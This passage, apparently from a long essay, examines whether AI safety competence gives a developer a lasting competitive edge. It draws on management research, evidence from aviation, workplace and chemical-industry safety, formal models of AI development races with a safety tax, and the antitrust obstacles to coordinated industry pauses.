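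The theory also predicts that dynamic capabilities matter most where technology changes quickly, because firms in stable industries have less need to rebuild what they do. Fainshmidt and colleagues found no support for this. *Revisiting the role of the environment in the capabilities-financial performance relationship* (Karna, Richter and Riesenkampff, 2016) combined 115 studies and found that a changing environment did strengthen the effect. It covered only financial performance and change in general, while Fainshmidt and colleagues looked at technological change, which may explain the disagreement. It is therefore unclear whether rapid change in AI makes dynamic capabilities more valuable than usual.

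Karna and colleagues also found that ordinary capabilities had a stronger effect in changing environments, and that their effect was about as large as that of dynamic capabilities. A developer may therefore gain as much from running its current filters well as from inventing new ones quickly.

A more basic doubt about dynamic capabilities is that good firms may all develop similar ones. Eisenhardt and Martin (2000) argue in *Dynamic Capabilities* that these capabilities are ordinary, identifiable processes, such as developing products or forming alliances, and that some ways of doing them work better than others. Firms that do them well therefore become alike in the features that matter, even if the details differ.

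Some drug companies had always rewarded scientists for publishing in journals, which kept the companies in touch with outside research. Others started because they were near a major university and absorbed its habits, or because new senior managers arrived. Eventually most drug companies did. No company needed to copy another, so it didn't matter how hard the practice would have been to copy. Something similar may have happened in early 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI developed filters against biological misuse within a few months of each other.

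Eisenhardt and Martin conclude that a dynamic capability can give a firm an advantage but probably not a lasting one. Any lasting advantage would come from what the firm builds with the capability. For a safety team, that might be a large collection of real attacks or a filter that few customers notice.

They also think such capabilities are fragile in very fast markets. A firm in a stable market can write down detailed procedures and improve them for years, but in a fast market people work from a few simple rules and learn by trying things. Staff easily forget unwritten rules, especially when the firm is growing quickly and people keep leaving. A leading firm can then lose its skill through its own growth, before any rival catches up.

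Small mistakes can help a firm learn. Eisenhardt and Martin cite a study of 241 acquisitions by 120 American firms, in which a moderate number of small mistakes led to better acquisition skills. People tend not to examine their successes, and a disaster makes them defensive. A developer that finds and investigates many minor failures in live use may therefore learn faster than one that has had no failures or one that has had a scandal.

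Eisenhardt and Martin accept that dynamic capabilities improve performance, so a correlation of about 0.3 can't show whether they are right. They dispute how long the improvement lasts, and a study that looks at each firm only once can't measure that.

### How long superior performance lasts

*Sustained Competitive Advantage* (2002), by Robert Wiggins and Timothy Ruefli, followed 6,772 American firms in 40 industries over 25 years and used statistical tests to identify those that clearly outperformed the typical firm in their industry. About 5% of the firms kept this up for at least ten years, and fewer than 0.5% for at least twenty.

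If each of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had an independent 5% chance of such a decade-long run, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. These companies may not be typical, and the run might have nothing to do with safety. Still, it would be unusual for any particular developer to stay ahead for a decade.

A few firms would have long runs of high profits even if profits were random. *How Long Must a Firm Be Great to Rule Out Chance?* (Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed, 2012) compared the records of American companies with what luck alone would produce, and found many more lasting winners than chance would explain. Lasting advantage therefore exists, but an observer needs a long record to tell a skilful firm from a lucky one, and no AI developer has a long enough one yet.

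Wiggins and Ruefli (2005), in *Schumpeter's ghost*, report that competitive advantage became harder to sustain over time across a broad range of industries, not only high technology. Firms that stayed ahead increasingly did so through a series of short advantages. A safety leader in AI would need to succeed in the same way.

A developer must be very consistent to keep a safety lead through many releases. Suppose it releases a new model every six months and has the same chance of keeping its lead each time. Leading for ten years without a break would take 20 successes in a row, and to have an even chance of that, the developer would need a 0.5^(1/20), or about 97%, chance of success each time. For five years, it would need about 93%. A developer can reach such figures only if its work on one model makes success with the next more likely.

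Other researchers disagree that advantages have been getting shorter. Vaaler and McNamara (2010), in *Are Technology-Intensive Industries More Dynamically Competitive?*, list two earlier multi-industry studies that found such a trend and two that didn't. In their own sample of 31 research-intensive American industries from 1978 to 1997, they found no sustained rise in the instability of firms' performance.

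*Changes in persistence of performance over time* (Bennett, 2020) suggests why the evidence has been so mixed. Since the 1980s, firms at the top of the performance rankings have become steadily more likely to stay there. But the link between one year's performance and the next was strongest in the mid-1980s and has risen and fallen since. In a summary of the work, Bennett explains that turnover has increased among firms lower down, while the leaders have pulled so far ahead that a bad year no longer drops them from the top.

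This resembles AI safety, where Anthropic and OpenAI have stayed ahead of other developers in most comparisons. But Bennett doesn't know what caused the pattern. The most promising explanations seem to be better technology and a closer match between talented managers and leading firms. Either could keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead whether or not customers care about safety.

*Performance persistence in the presence of higher-order resources* gives the most optimistic figure, an average life of about 18 years for a competitive advantage. The figure comes from a mathematical model that includes abilities such as strategic planning and forecasting, which don't raise profits directly but help a firm keep acquiring brands, patents and other resources that do. It is compatible with the finding that few firms excel for ten years, because most firms may never gain a large advantage. The result suggests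 that firms can sustain an advantage for a long time by renewing their resources, at least in industries where brands and patents keep their value longer than a language model does.

### What survived of quality management

In the 1980s many American manufacturers lost customers to Japanese rivals whose products had fewer faults, and responded by adopting total quality management. They trained staff in statistics, measured defects, compared themselves with the best firms and redesigned their processes. Like AI safety today, total quality management was a set of published methods for making a product more reliable, and consultants sold them to any firm.

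Powell (1995), in *Total Quality Management as Competitive Advantage*, surveyed executives at 54 firms in the north-eastern United States. Firms that used the best-known tools of quality management, such as quality training, benchmarking and process improvement, generally didn't perform better. Better performance was associated with three less tangible features: an open culture, employees with the power to act and committed senior managers. Powell concluded that firms with these features could outperform their competitors even without a quality programme.

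This finding supports the argument that a rival can copy a safety method without copying the skill behind it. In an open culture, a tester might be able to delay a launch, or an engineer might report a strange transcript without fear of blame. If Powell is right, a developer with this kind of culture would do well with almost any reasonable set of safety methods.

The study is too small to settle the matter, though. With 54 firms, a correlation must reach about 0.27 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The average correlation Crook and colleagues found, 0.22, would often miss that threshold in a sample this size, so the tools may have helped somewhat. The executives also rated their own firms' performance, and people at a successful company may be more inclined to describe its culture as open.

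Larger studies relied on outside evidence. Hendricks and Singhal (2001), in *The Long-Run Stock Price Performance of Firms with Effective TQM Programs*, compared winners of quality awards with similar firms. The two groups' shares performed about equally while the winners were setting up their programmes. In the years after the award, the winners' shares did better by 38% to 46%, depending on the comparison group. An award is a sign that a programme worked, so the result doesn't show what a typical firm could expect from starting one. It does suggest that investors were slow to recognise the value of effective quality management, even though the methods were public.

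*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) examined nearly 1,000 companies in California. Those that adopted ISO 9001, an international standard for managing quality, survived more often and grew faster in sales and employment than similar companies that didn't. Customers could check for a certificate before signing a contract, which may explain some of the extra sales. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI, might bring early adopters among AI suppliers a similar benefit until their rivals are certified too.

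Car buyers eventually notice most defects, but AI customers can't check some kinds of safety at all. Factories also change slowly enough for a good habit to stay useful for years.

### Air crashes and airline profits

Safety records differ from quality in general because serious failures are rare and their victims may not be customers. Economists have closely studied three industries that resemble frontier AI in different ways.

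| | Airlines | Workplaces | Chemical plants | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do buyers see failures? | Yes, if there is a crash | Rarely | Explosions more than emissions | Errors often, hidden misalignment perhaps never |
| Who bears most of the harm? | Passengers and crew | Employees | Employees and neighbours | Customers or outsiders, depending on the failure |
| How fast does the technology change? | Over decades | Usually over years | Over years or decades | Within months |
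| Who pays? | The airline and its insurers | The employer, largely through compulsory insurance | The company, sometimes after long disputes | Courts have yet to settle this |

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that US airlines' shares lost about 1% of their value on average after serious accidents between 1960 and 1985, compared with what the rest of the market would have predicted. This loss was far smaller than the accidents' cost to society. Airlines should be where the market is most likely to reward safety, because crashes are widely publicized and most of the victims are customers.

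They also looked at whether crashes reduced the number of passengers. Crashes had hardly any effect on demand before the US government deregulated air travel in 1978, and there was only weak evidence of a fall afterwards.

Passengers can reasonably stay with an airline after a crash. Suppose half of all airlines crash once in ten million flights and the other half twice. A passenger who doesn't know which kind an airline is would estimate its risk at 1.5 crashes per ten million flights. After one crash, the chance that it is one of the worse airlines rises from a half to two thirds, so the estimate rises only to about 1.67. Few people would pay much to avoid that increase. When failures are very rare, a single one reveals little about a company's skill, and this should also be true of serious AI accidents.

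Investors seem to care who was at fault for an accident. *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (Mitchell and Maloney, 1989) found that an airline's shares fell significantly after crashes that were its own fault but not after other crashes. It attributed part of the loss to higher insurance premiums and the rest to damage to the airline's brand. Public investigators establish the cause of nearly every crash, which helps airlines show when they were not at fault. AI has no investigative body with comparable experience, so a careful developer may find it harder to show that an accident was the customer's fault.

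An airline's crash can help or hurt its rivals. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) compared the share prices of airlines that competed with the crashed carrier on many routes with those of airlines that didn't, and found signs that some passengers switched to a rival and others flew less. A company whose AI agent has leaked data might likewise switch to another developer or stop using agents for confidential work.

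Profit can also affect safety. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, found that among 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986, less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents, particularly the smaller ones. Airlines short of money may have spent less on maintenance and training. If the same is true of AI, a strong safety record may partly result from commercial success. Anthropic can afford a large safety team because its models sell, so having both good sales and good safety results doesn't show that either caused the other.

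Madsen (2013), in *Perils and Profits*, found that accidents and minor incidents were most likely at American airlines whose profits were close to their targets. Managers who can just reach a target have a strong reason to postpone an expensive repair, while those far above or below it have less to gain. This could matter for publicly traded developers, because a short delay in releasing a model can cause a quarter's revenue to miss analysts' forecasts.

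The heaviest penalties in aviation have come through regulators. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and the US regulator grounded the plane for 20 months. The crashes and grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Airbus overtook Boeing in yearly deliveries in 2019, but airlines couldn't easily switch because Airbus already had years of orders to fill. An AI developer has less of this protection, since its customers can usually change models within weeks or months. It could lose a large share of them during a long government ban.

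### Injuries at work

Workplace safety resembles third-party safety in AI because customers can't see it in the product. A shopper can't tell from a piece of furniture whether the worker who made it was injured, so any financial reward for workplace safety has to come mostly from lower costs.

A regulator in California chose some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection at random, which allowed an unusually good test of the effects of inspections. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible workplaces that were not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The study found no sign that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or companies' chances of survival.

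The inspected firms were chosen at random, so healthier finances or better managers can't explain the result. It suggests that a moderate improvement in safety needn't put a company at a disadvantage, but it doesn't show an advantage, since inspected firms didn't detectably do better than the rest. The firms hadn't made these improvements until an inspector came, so either their managers had overlooked a saving or the changes cost about as much as they saved.

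The study would have missed a small effect of safety on survival, such as a rise or fall of two or three percentage points in the rate of closure. If about 10% of the firms in each group had closed, the difference between the groups would have had a margin of error of about four points.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) later confirmed the effect on injuries, using a federal programme that also assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented about 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

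Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years for *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival* (2020). Organisations that provided a safe workplace were generally less likely to survive and survived for a shorter time. The organisations otherwise most likely to survive gained the most from being unsafe. The researchers concluded that the market alone won't make workplaces safe.

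The Oregon study is large enough to detect small differences in survival, but nobody assigned safety to those organisations at random. A factory busy with orders might both injure more workers and stay in business longer. The Oregon study therefore describes what happens to firms that make their own choices, and the Californian study is better evidence of what happens when a firm is made to improve. Both results could be true if cheap improvements pay for themselves and more ambitious ones don't.

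An AI developer faces a similar choice. A rule requiring a cheap misuse filter would probably do it little commercial harm. Delaying a powerful model for months to rule out an unlikely danger is more like the ambitious improvements, and the Oregon study gives no reason to expect the market to reward the delay.

Employers bear some of the cost of injuries because American states generally require them to insure their workers, and an employer with many claims usually pays higher premiums. No such insurance covers outsiders harmed by an AI model, so a developer that leaves them unprotected may save even more than an unsafe employer does.

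Publicity can partly make up for weak financial incentives. Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, studied press releases in which the US workplace safety regulator named employers that had committed serious violations. Other workplaces nearby then complied better and had fewer injuries. One press release achieved as much as about 210 additional inspections would have. Frontier developers are few and famous, so bad publicity might affect them at least as strongly. But the press releases narrowed the gap between employers by improving the laggards, which works against a lasting lead for the safest one.

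### What a neighbour's accident costs

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Blacconiere and Patten (1994), in *Environmental Disclosures, Regulatory Costs, and Changes in Firm Value*, examined 47 other American chemical companies and found that their shares fell too. Companies that had told investors more about their environmental record lost less. Investors apparently expected stricter rules for the whole industry and thought that companies that had disclosed more would cope better.

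Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found the same kind of damage over a longer period. An accident at one chemical firm hurt the share prices of others. The damage lessened after the American industry launched Responsible Care, a programme in which companies promised to follow shared principles on health, safety and the environment.

Responsible Care seems to have protected its members' reputations without making all of them cleaner. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied emissions from about 3,600 plants and found that members improved more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties, so a company could join for the reputation and change little.

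Newer research partly revises this view. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) compared members' plants with similar plants owned by other companies and found that membership raised toxic air pollution by about 16%. But their *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%, or three a year for every 100 plants.

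Companies that shared their methods got better at preventing the failures that hurt them, but not those that hurt other people. This makes commercial sense, because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment, stops production and attracts news coverage, while a steady leak of toxic gas mostly harms neighbours who may never learn of it. Frontier developers have a similar reason to put customer safety before third-party safety.

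A safety leader also gains less from a rival's accident when the damage spreads to other companies. After a plane crash, some passengers moved to another airline. After a chemical disaster, other chemical companies also lost value, because people feared the whole industry and governments regulated all of it. An AI accident could have either effect. If one developer's agent loses a customer's money, that customer can go to a competitor. If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, governments would probably restrict every developer that could have built a similar model.

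Developers already have a reason to publish safety methods because they want to avoid such restrictions, and this can outweigh the value of a lead. Suppose a rival has a 10% chance of causing an accident that would cost the leader $5 billion through new restrictions, and the leader could halve that chance by sharing a defence. Sharing would save the leader an expected $250 million, so it would be more profitable than keeping the defence private if the lead earned less than that in extra profit.

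## What each outcome does to the race between developers

A developer's spending on safety also affects how its rivals behave. A rival that is behind has a reason to copy safety work if it earns a profit, but can catch up by neglecting it if it is a handicap. Several researchers have built formal models of such races, which leave out a great deal but show which assumptions matter.

### Skimping on safety to win

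The best-known model comes from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

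score = c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its hostility towards the others. It doesn't mind who wins when *e* = 0, but as *e* rises to 1, another team's success becomes as bad as a disaster.

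A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. In return, it accepts an extra chance ε of disaster in the one case in *n* in which it would have won anyway. If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, these effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

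| Teams | Hostility | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous here, and less hostility between them makes it safer. But extra teams don't add danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others.

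Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know their positions. A team that knows a rival is right behind it cuts safety to stay in front, while a team that knows nothing about its position takes moderate precautions.

### Adding the safety tax

In this model, a point of safety always costs a point of score. The following extension is an illustration and isn't part of the original paper. It multiplies safety by a safety tax τ:

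score = c − τ × s

Suppose a leader and its rival are equally safe, but the rival's capability is lower by a gap *g*. To win, the rival must cut its safety by more than *g*/τ. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader will lower its safety to *g*/(τ*e*), the highest level at which the rival gains nothing by undercutting it. The table uses a gap of 0.1 and a hostility of 1.

| Safety tax τ | Cut the rival needs to win | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
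|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.2 | More than 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.05 | More than 2, which is impossible | 1 | 0% |
| Negative | No cut helps | 1 | 0% |

A negative tax means that safety makes a developer more competitive, so a rival that cuts it falls further behind. The race can also become safe under a positive tax, as long as the tax is small compared with the gap between the developers.

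That condition is harder to meet in a close race. If the gap were 0.01 instead of 0.1, a tax of 0.05 would no longer protect the leader, whose safety would drop to 0.2. Two developers that are almost level may therefore skimp on precautions even when the tax is small.

### Whether cheaper safety encourages recklessness

Developers with better safeguards may build more dangerous models, just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. If so, making safety easier to achieve could reduce risk only slightly or even increase it.

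In the extended model, lowering the score penalty for safety can only reduce the risk. Dividing every score by τ gives the original model with a maximum capability of μ/τ instead of μ, and Armstrong and colleagues find that a higher maximum always lowers the risk. But capability isn't dangerous in their model, so teams can't respond to a better safeguard by building something riskier.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows for that response. Two firms choose how fast to improve their models, while a safety threshold rises at a steady rate as alignment research and institutions catch up. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. The firms can race anyway, or they can hold back to let safety keep up, which the paper calls pacing.

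They find that faster progress in safety favours pacing, whereas a lower risk of disaster favours racing. The effect of a better safety method therefore depends on which of these it produces.

For example, suppose the threshold rises half as fast as the firms could advance, and a year of joint racing raises both firms' profits by about 20%. If the risk above the threshold is constant, the model's formulas imply that both firms earn more by pacing than by racing only when the risk exceeds 10% a year. A safeguard that cuts the risk from 12% to 8% a year could then persuade two firms that had been pacing to race. Their chance of a disaster within ten years would rise from zero to about 55%.

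If the firms were already racing, the same safeguard would lower that chance from about 70% to 55%. The objection is therefore strongest when developers are holding back because they fear an accident, which hasn't been the case for most of the recent past. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei writes that AI has been advancing very fast since about the summer, and asks the industry to slow down. Cheaper safety should reduce risk while developers are racing, but it could weaken a slowdown that depended on fear of an accident.

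More safety research may also reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than slower development would. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three developers during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When the developers race, the period lasts 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. If each developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety research from 5% to 25%, that chance would fall to 53.6%. If a common rule stretched the period to 69 months instead, it would fall to 4.1%.

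The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and isn't an estimate of the real risk. Gan also assumes steeply diminishing returns, so five times as much computing power makes safety research only about 1.6 times as fast. A new method that made the research itself more productive could help more than added computing power. Governments could encourage such work with subsidies, which Gan says Jensen and colleagues modelled in 2023.

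### If safety is a lasting advantage

A developer that profits from its safety competence has reason to be careful but also to keep its methods secret, and in the extended model that secrecy can be dangerous.

Suppose Developer A has a private method that reduces its safety tax to 0.05, while Developer B still has a tax of 1. B is slightly more capable, with 0.50 against A's 0.48. A can be completely safe and still score 0.43. B can beat that only if its safety is below 0.07, which means more than a 93% chance of disaster. If A shared the method, B could also be completely safe, score 0.45 and win. Keeping the method private therefore helps A's chance of winning but makes a victory by B far more dangerous.

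B would take the gamble only if its hostility were above about 0.93. At a hostility of 0.5, it would much rather let A win safely than accept a 93% chance of disaster. Secrecy about safety methods is therefore most dangerous between bitter rivals, who are also the least likely to share them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would encourage secrecy and make it much harder for the racing countries, presumably the United States and China, to cooperate on essential safety research.

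The models differ on the effect of secrecy about capability. In *Racing to the precipice*, teams that know how close their rivals are take more risks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because teams in *Racing to the precipice* choose their safety once, so they can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a lack of it, while Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms can respond to each other over time. Frontier developers compete for years, so that assumption seems closer to their situation.

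Gan also models a case where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately. No developer can get ahead, and each bears all of the danger its research adds. In the model, the developers slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Sharing only safety methods wouldn't have this effect, because a developer could still win by being more capable. In practice, companies would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

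### If safety methods become standard

Commoditization lowers the safety tax for every developer, including those that would never have invented the methods. In the example, B gets A's method, so it has no reason to gamble. This should reduce the danger from a careless winner more than a safety lead held by one company would.

Some of this sharing is organised through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes the Forum's voluntary arrangement for sharing information between members and its fund for independent safety research. The public knows very little about how the information-sharing works. xAI and the Chinese developers aren't members, so the companies with the weakest safeguards may benefit least.

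The drawback is that fewer developers have a reason to invent the next method. Suppose a method costs $1 billion to develop and would prevent accidents that would cost each of five developers $300 million, for a total saving of $1.5 billion. A developer that paid for it alone would lose $700 million, so each will wait for another to do it. If they split the cost, each would pay $200 million and come out $100 million ahead.

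This problem is smaller for failures that AI agents can already reduce cheaply, such as prompt injection, and larger for hidden misalignment. If safety becomes a commodity, every developer may therefore have good defences against prompt injection but do too little work on the dangers that customers can't see.

Cheap safety methods also don't make developers slow down. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer adequate safety, they will compete on capability and price, and may well compete harder. *Against racing to AGI*, a 2025 paper, points out that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. Safety methods that were adequate for one generation of models may not be adequate for the next.

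### If safety is a handicap

Here the tax is high, and a developer that is behind can gain a lot by cutting corners. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) call this a "collective action problem" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). All developers would be better off if they cooperated, but each believes it is better off defecting. An invented example gives a developer's yearly profit in billions of dollars.

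| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 4 |
| Developer is careless | 12 | 6 |

Whatever the rival does, the developer earns $2 billion more by being careless. The rival faces the same choice. Both end up careless and earn $6 billion each instead of $10 billion, because accidents and hasty regulation hurt them both.

If customers paid a careful developer an extra $3 billion, it would be careful whatever its rival did. A smaller change could also help. If being the only careless developer cost $3 billion, because regulators and journalists singled it out, the $12 billion in the table would become $9 billion, and each developer would do best by copying the other. Both would then be careful if they trusted each other, and careless otherwise. Fudenberg and Koh find the same at intermediate levels of risk, where both racing and pacing can be stable.

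People in an experiment behaved much like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants based their choices on their opponent's previous choices and their own position in the race. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The participants weren't running companies, but the result supports the assumption that the laggard is most tempted to cut safety. Jagadeesan and colleagues' newcomer would find cutting safety even easier, because it attracts less scrutiny than established companies.

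It also matters who an accident harms. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race in which careless developers move faster and save money but may lose everything they have gained in a disaster that affects no one else. That is a reasonable description of an agent that ruins its developer's reputation. This risk gives developers some reason to be careful, but the risk of a catastrophe that harms everyone gives them less.

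A developer faces several of these situations at once. Its safety tax may be negative for preventing hijacks, close to zero for ordinary misuse filters and high for delaying a model. We should therefore expect developers to protect customers well but hurry releases, and that seems to be roughly what is happening.

One developer slowing down doesn't end the race. In Gan's model, when a single developer slows to the pace that would be best for all of them, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace. In an essay that Felstead quotes, Anthropic similarly said that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is". Developers do sometimes pause even when their rivals don't. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach of Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its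 model training. But OpenAI paused in response to its own accident, which is easier to justify to investors than pausing to prevent one.

### Imitation or common pressure

The spread of safety frameworks may be the best test of whether the race to the top that Anthropic's founders hoped for can happen. If one company's framework led the others to write theirs, a careful leader can improve the whole industry, but the leader's example may not have mattered if governments prompted them all.

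The dates fit both explanations. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs that February.

The government deadline probably explains why four companies chose the same month, since they would be unlikely to do so just because Anthropic had impressed them. OpenAI's framework is better evidence of imitation, because it came three months after Anthropic's and well before the Seoul promise. Even so, the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of its own summit in November 2023.

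Anthropic may also have influenced rivals through governments, since officials could ask for frameworks more easily once a company had shown what one looked like. If so, both explanations are partly right, and rivals would have adopted frameworks more slowly without the official deadline.

A rival copying an expensive practice that no government had requested would be better evidence of a race to the top. The filters against biological misuse nearly fit this description, but Anthropic and OpenAI probably developed theirs separately. Developers can also copy each other in lowering safety standards, and several have since weakened their promises to pause.

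The latest common promise clearly involved the government. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

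The accord includes no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan expects its audits to reduce risk somewhat but not to slow the race, since each developer gains as much as before from speeding up. Amodei no longer relies on a race to the top alone. In his September essay, he argues that fully addressing the risks also requires developers to slow the growth of capabilities.

### What competitors may agree to

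Developers that agree to slow down together may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, without considering the reasons for them. An agreement to limit output is usually illegal per se, and a joint pause closely resembles one.

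Courts may not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. A society of engineers once argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

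The legal risk depends on what developers do together. The following table is based mainly on Felstead's two articles.

| What developers do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety method | Little, because they make no agreement |
| Do joint safety research | Moderate to low, since courts would probably apply the rule of reason |
| Share attacks and other security threats | Uncertain, though a 2015 law on cybersecurity may protect some of it |
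| Pause separately under public pressure | Little, because each decides for itself |
| Each hire the same auditor, which can order pauses | Higher, but easier to defend than a direct agreement |
| Agree with each other to pause | High, possibly illegal whatever the reason |

The features that make a pause work also make it legally risky. Developers will keep their promise to pause only if they can check on each other and punish anyone who breaks it. But a plaintiff would use written terms, inspections and penalties to prove that an agreement exists.

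Antitrust law therefore interferes least with commoditization, which requires developers to share methods, and most with the remedy for a handicap, which requires them to slow down together. Fear of the law may still discourage harmless sharing. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they may have done this because they were worried about regulators. They may also have wanted to protect their secrets, a motive that changing antitrust law would not remove.

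In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google, accusing them of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that this could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made an agreement, and publicly supporting the same idea may not count as one.

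Amodei had asked for an exemption from antitrust law earlier that month. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, responded that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. A Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the administration shares his suspicion.

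A joint slowdown would protect the companies that are ahead, and they could use the time to earn more from the models they already have. If rules then kept newcomers out, the leaders would have a lasting advantage that had little to do with safety competence. But Armstrong and colleagues' results imply that fewer competitors usually make a race safer, so a policy that is bad for competition could still reduce the danger.

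Most of the antitrust experts surveyed for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that restrict competition. The government withdrew its general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. New guidelines could at least clarify which kinds of safety research developers can share without breaking antitrust law.

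Congress could also widen the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers joint research. The act requires courts to judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. It excludes agreements to restrict output, so it doesn't cover a pause. Felstead proposes an exception for temporary restrictions that respond to a specific danger and that the authorities can review.

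A law that required developers to stop at certain danger levels would avoid most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal order aren't conspiring. Developers also wouldn't have to trust each other. In November, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), alongside steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. But an American law wouldn't bind DeepSeek or Alibaba in China, so American developers could still fear losing to them.

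## How long voluntary safety spending lasts

Voluntary safety spending is what a developer spends on safety beyond both what the law requires and what customers pay for. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year on safety. The law requires $200 million of this, and customers pay enough extra to cover $600 million, including the $200 million the law requires. The other $400 million is voluntary. Most of it probably protects third parties, since customers seldom pay to protect them.

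A delay also counts as voluntary spending if it costs the developer sales and neither the law nor customers require it. A developer can stop all voluntary spending without breaking the law or losing a customer.

### What each outcome predicts

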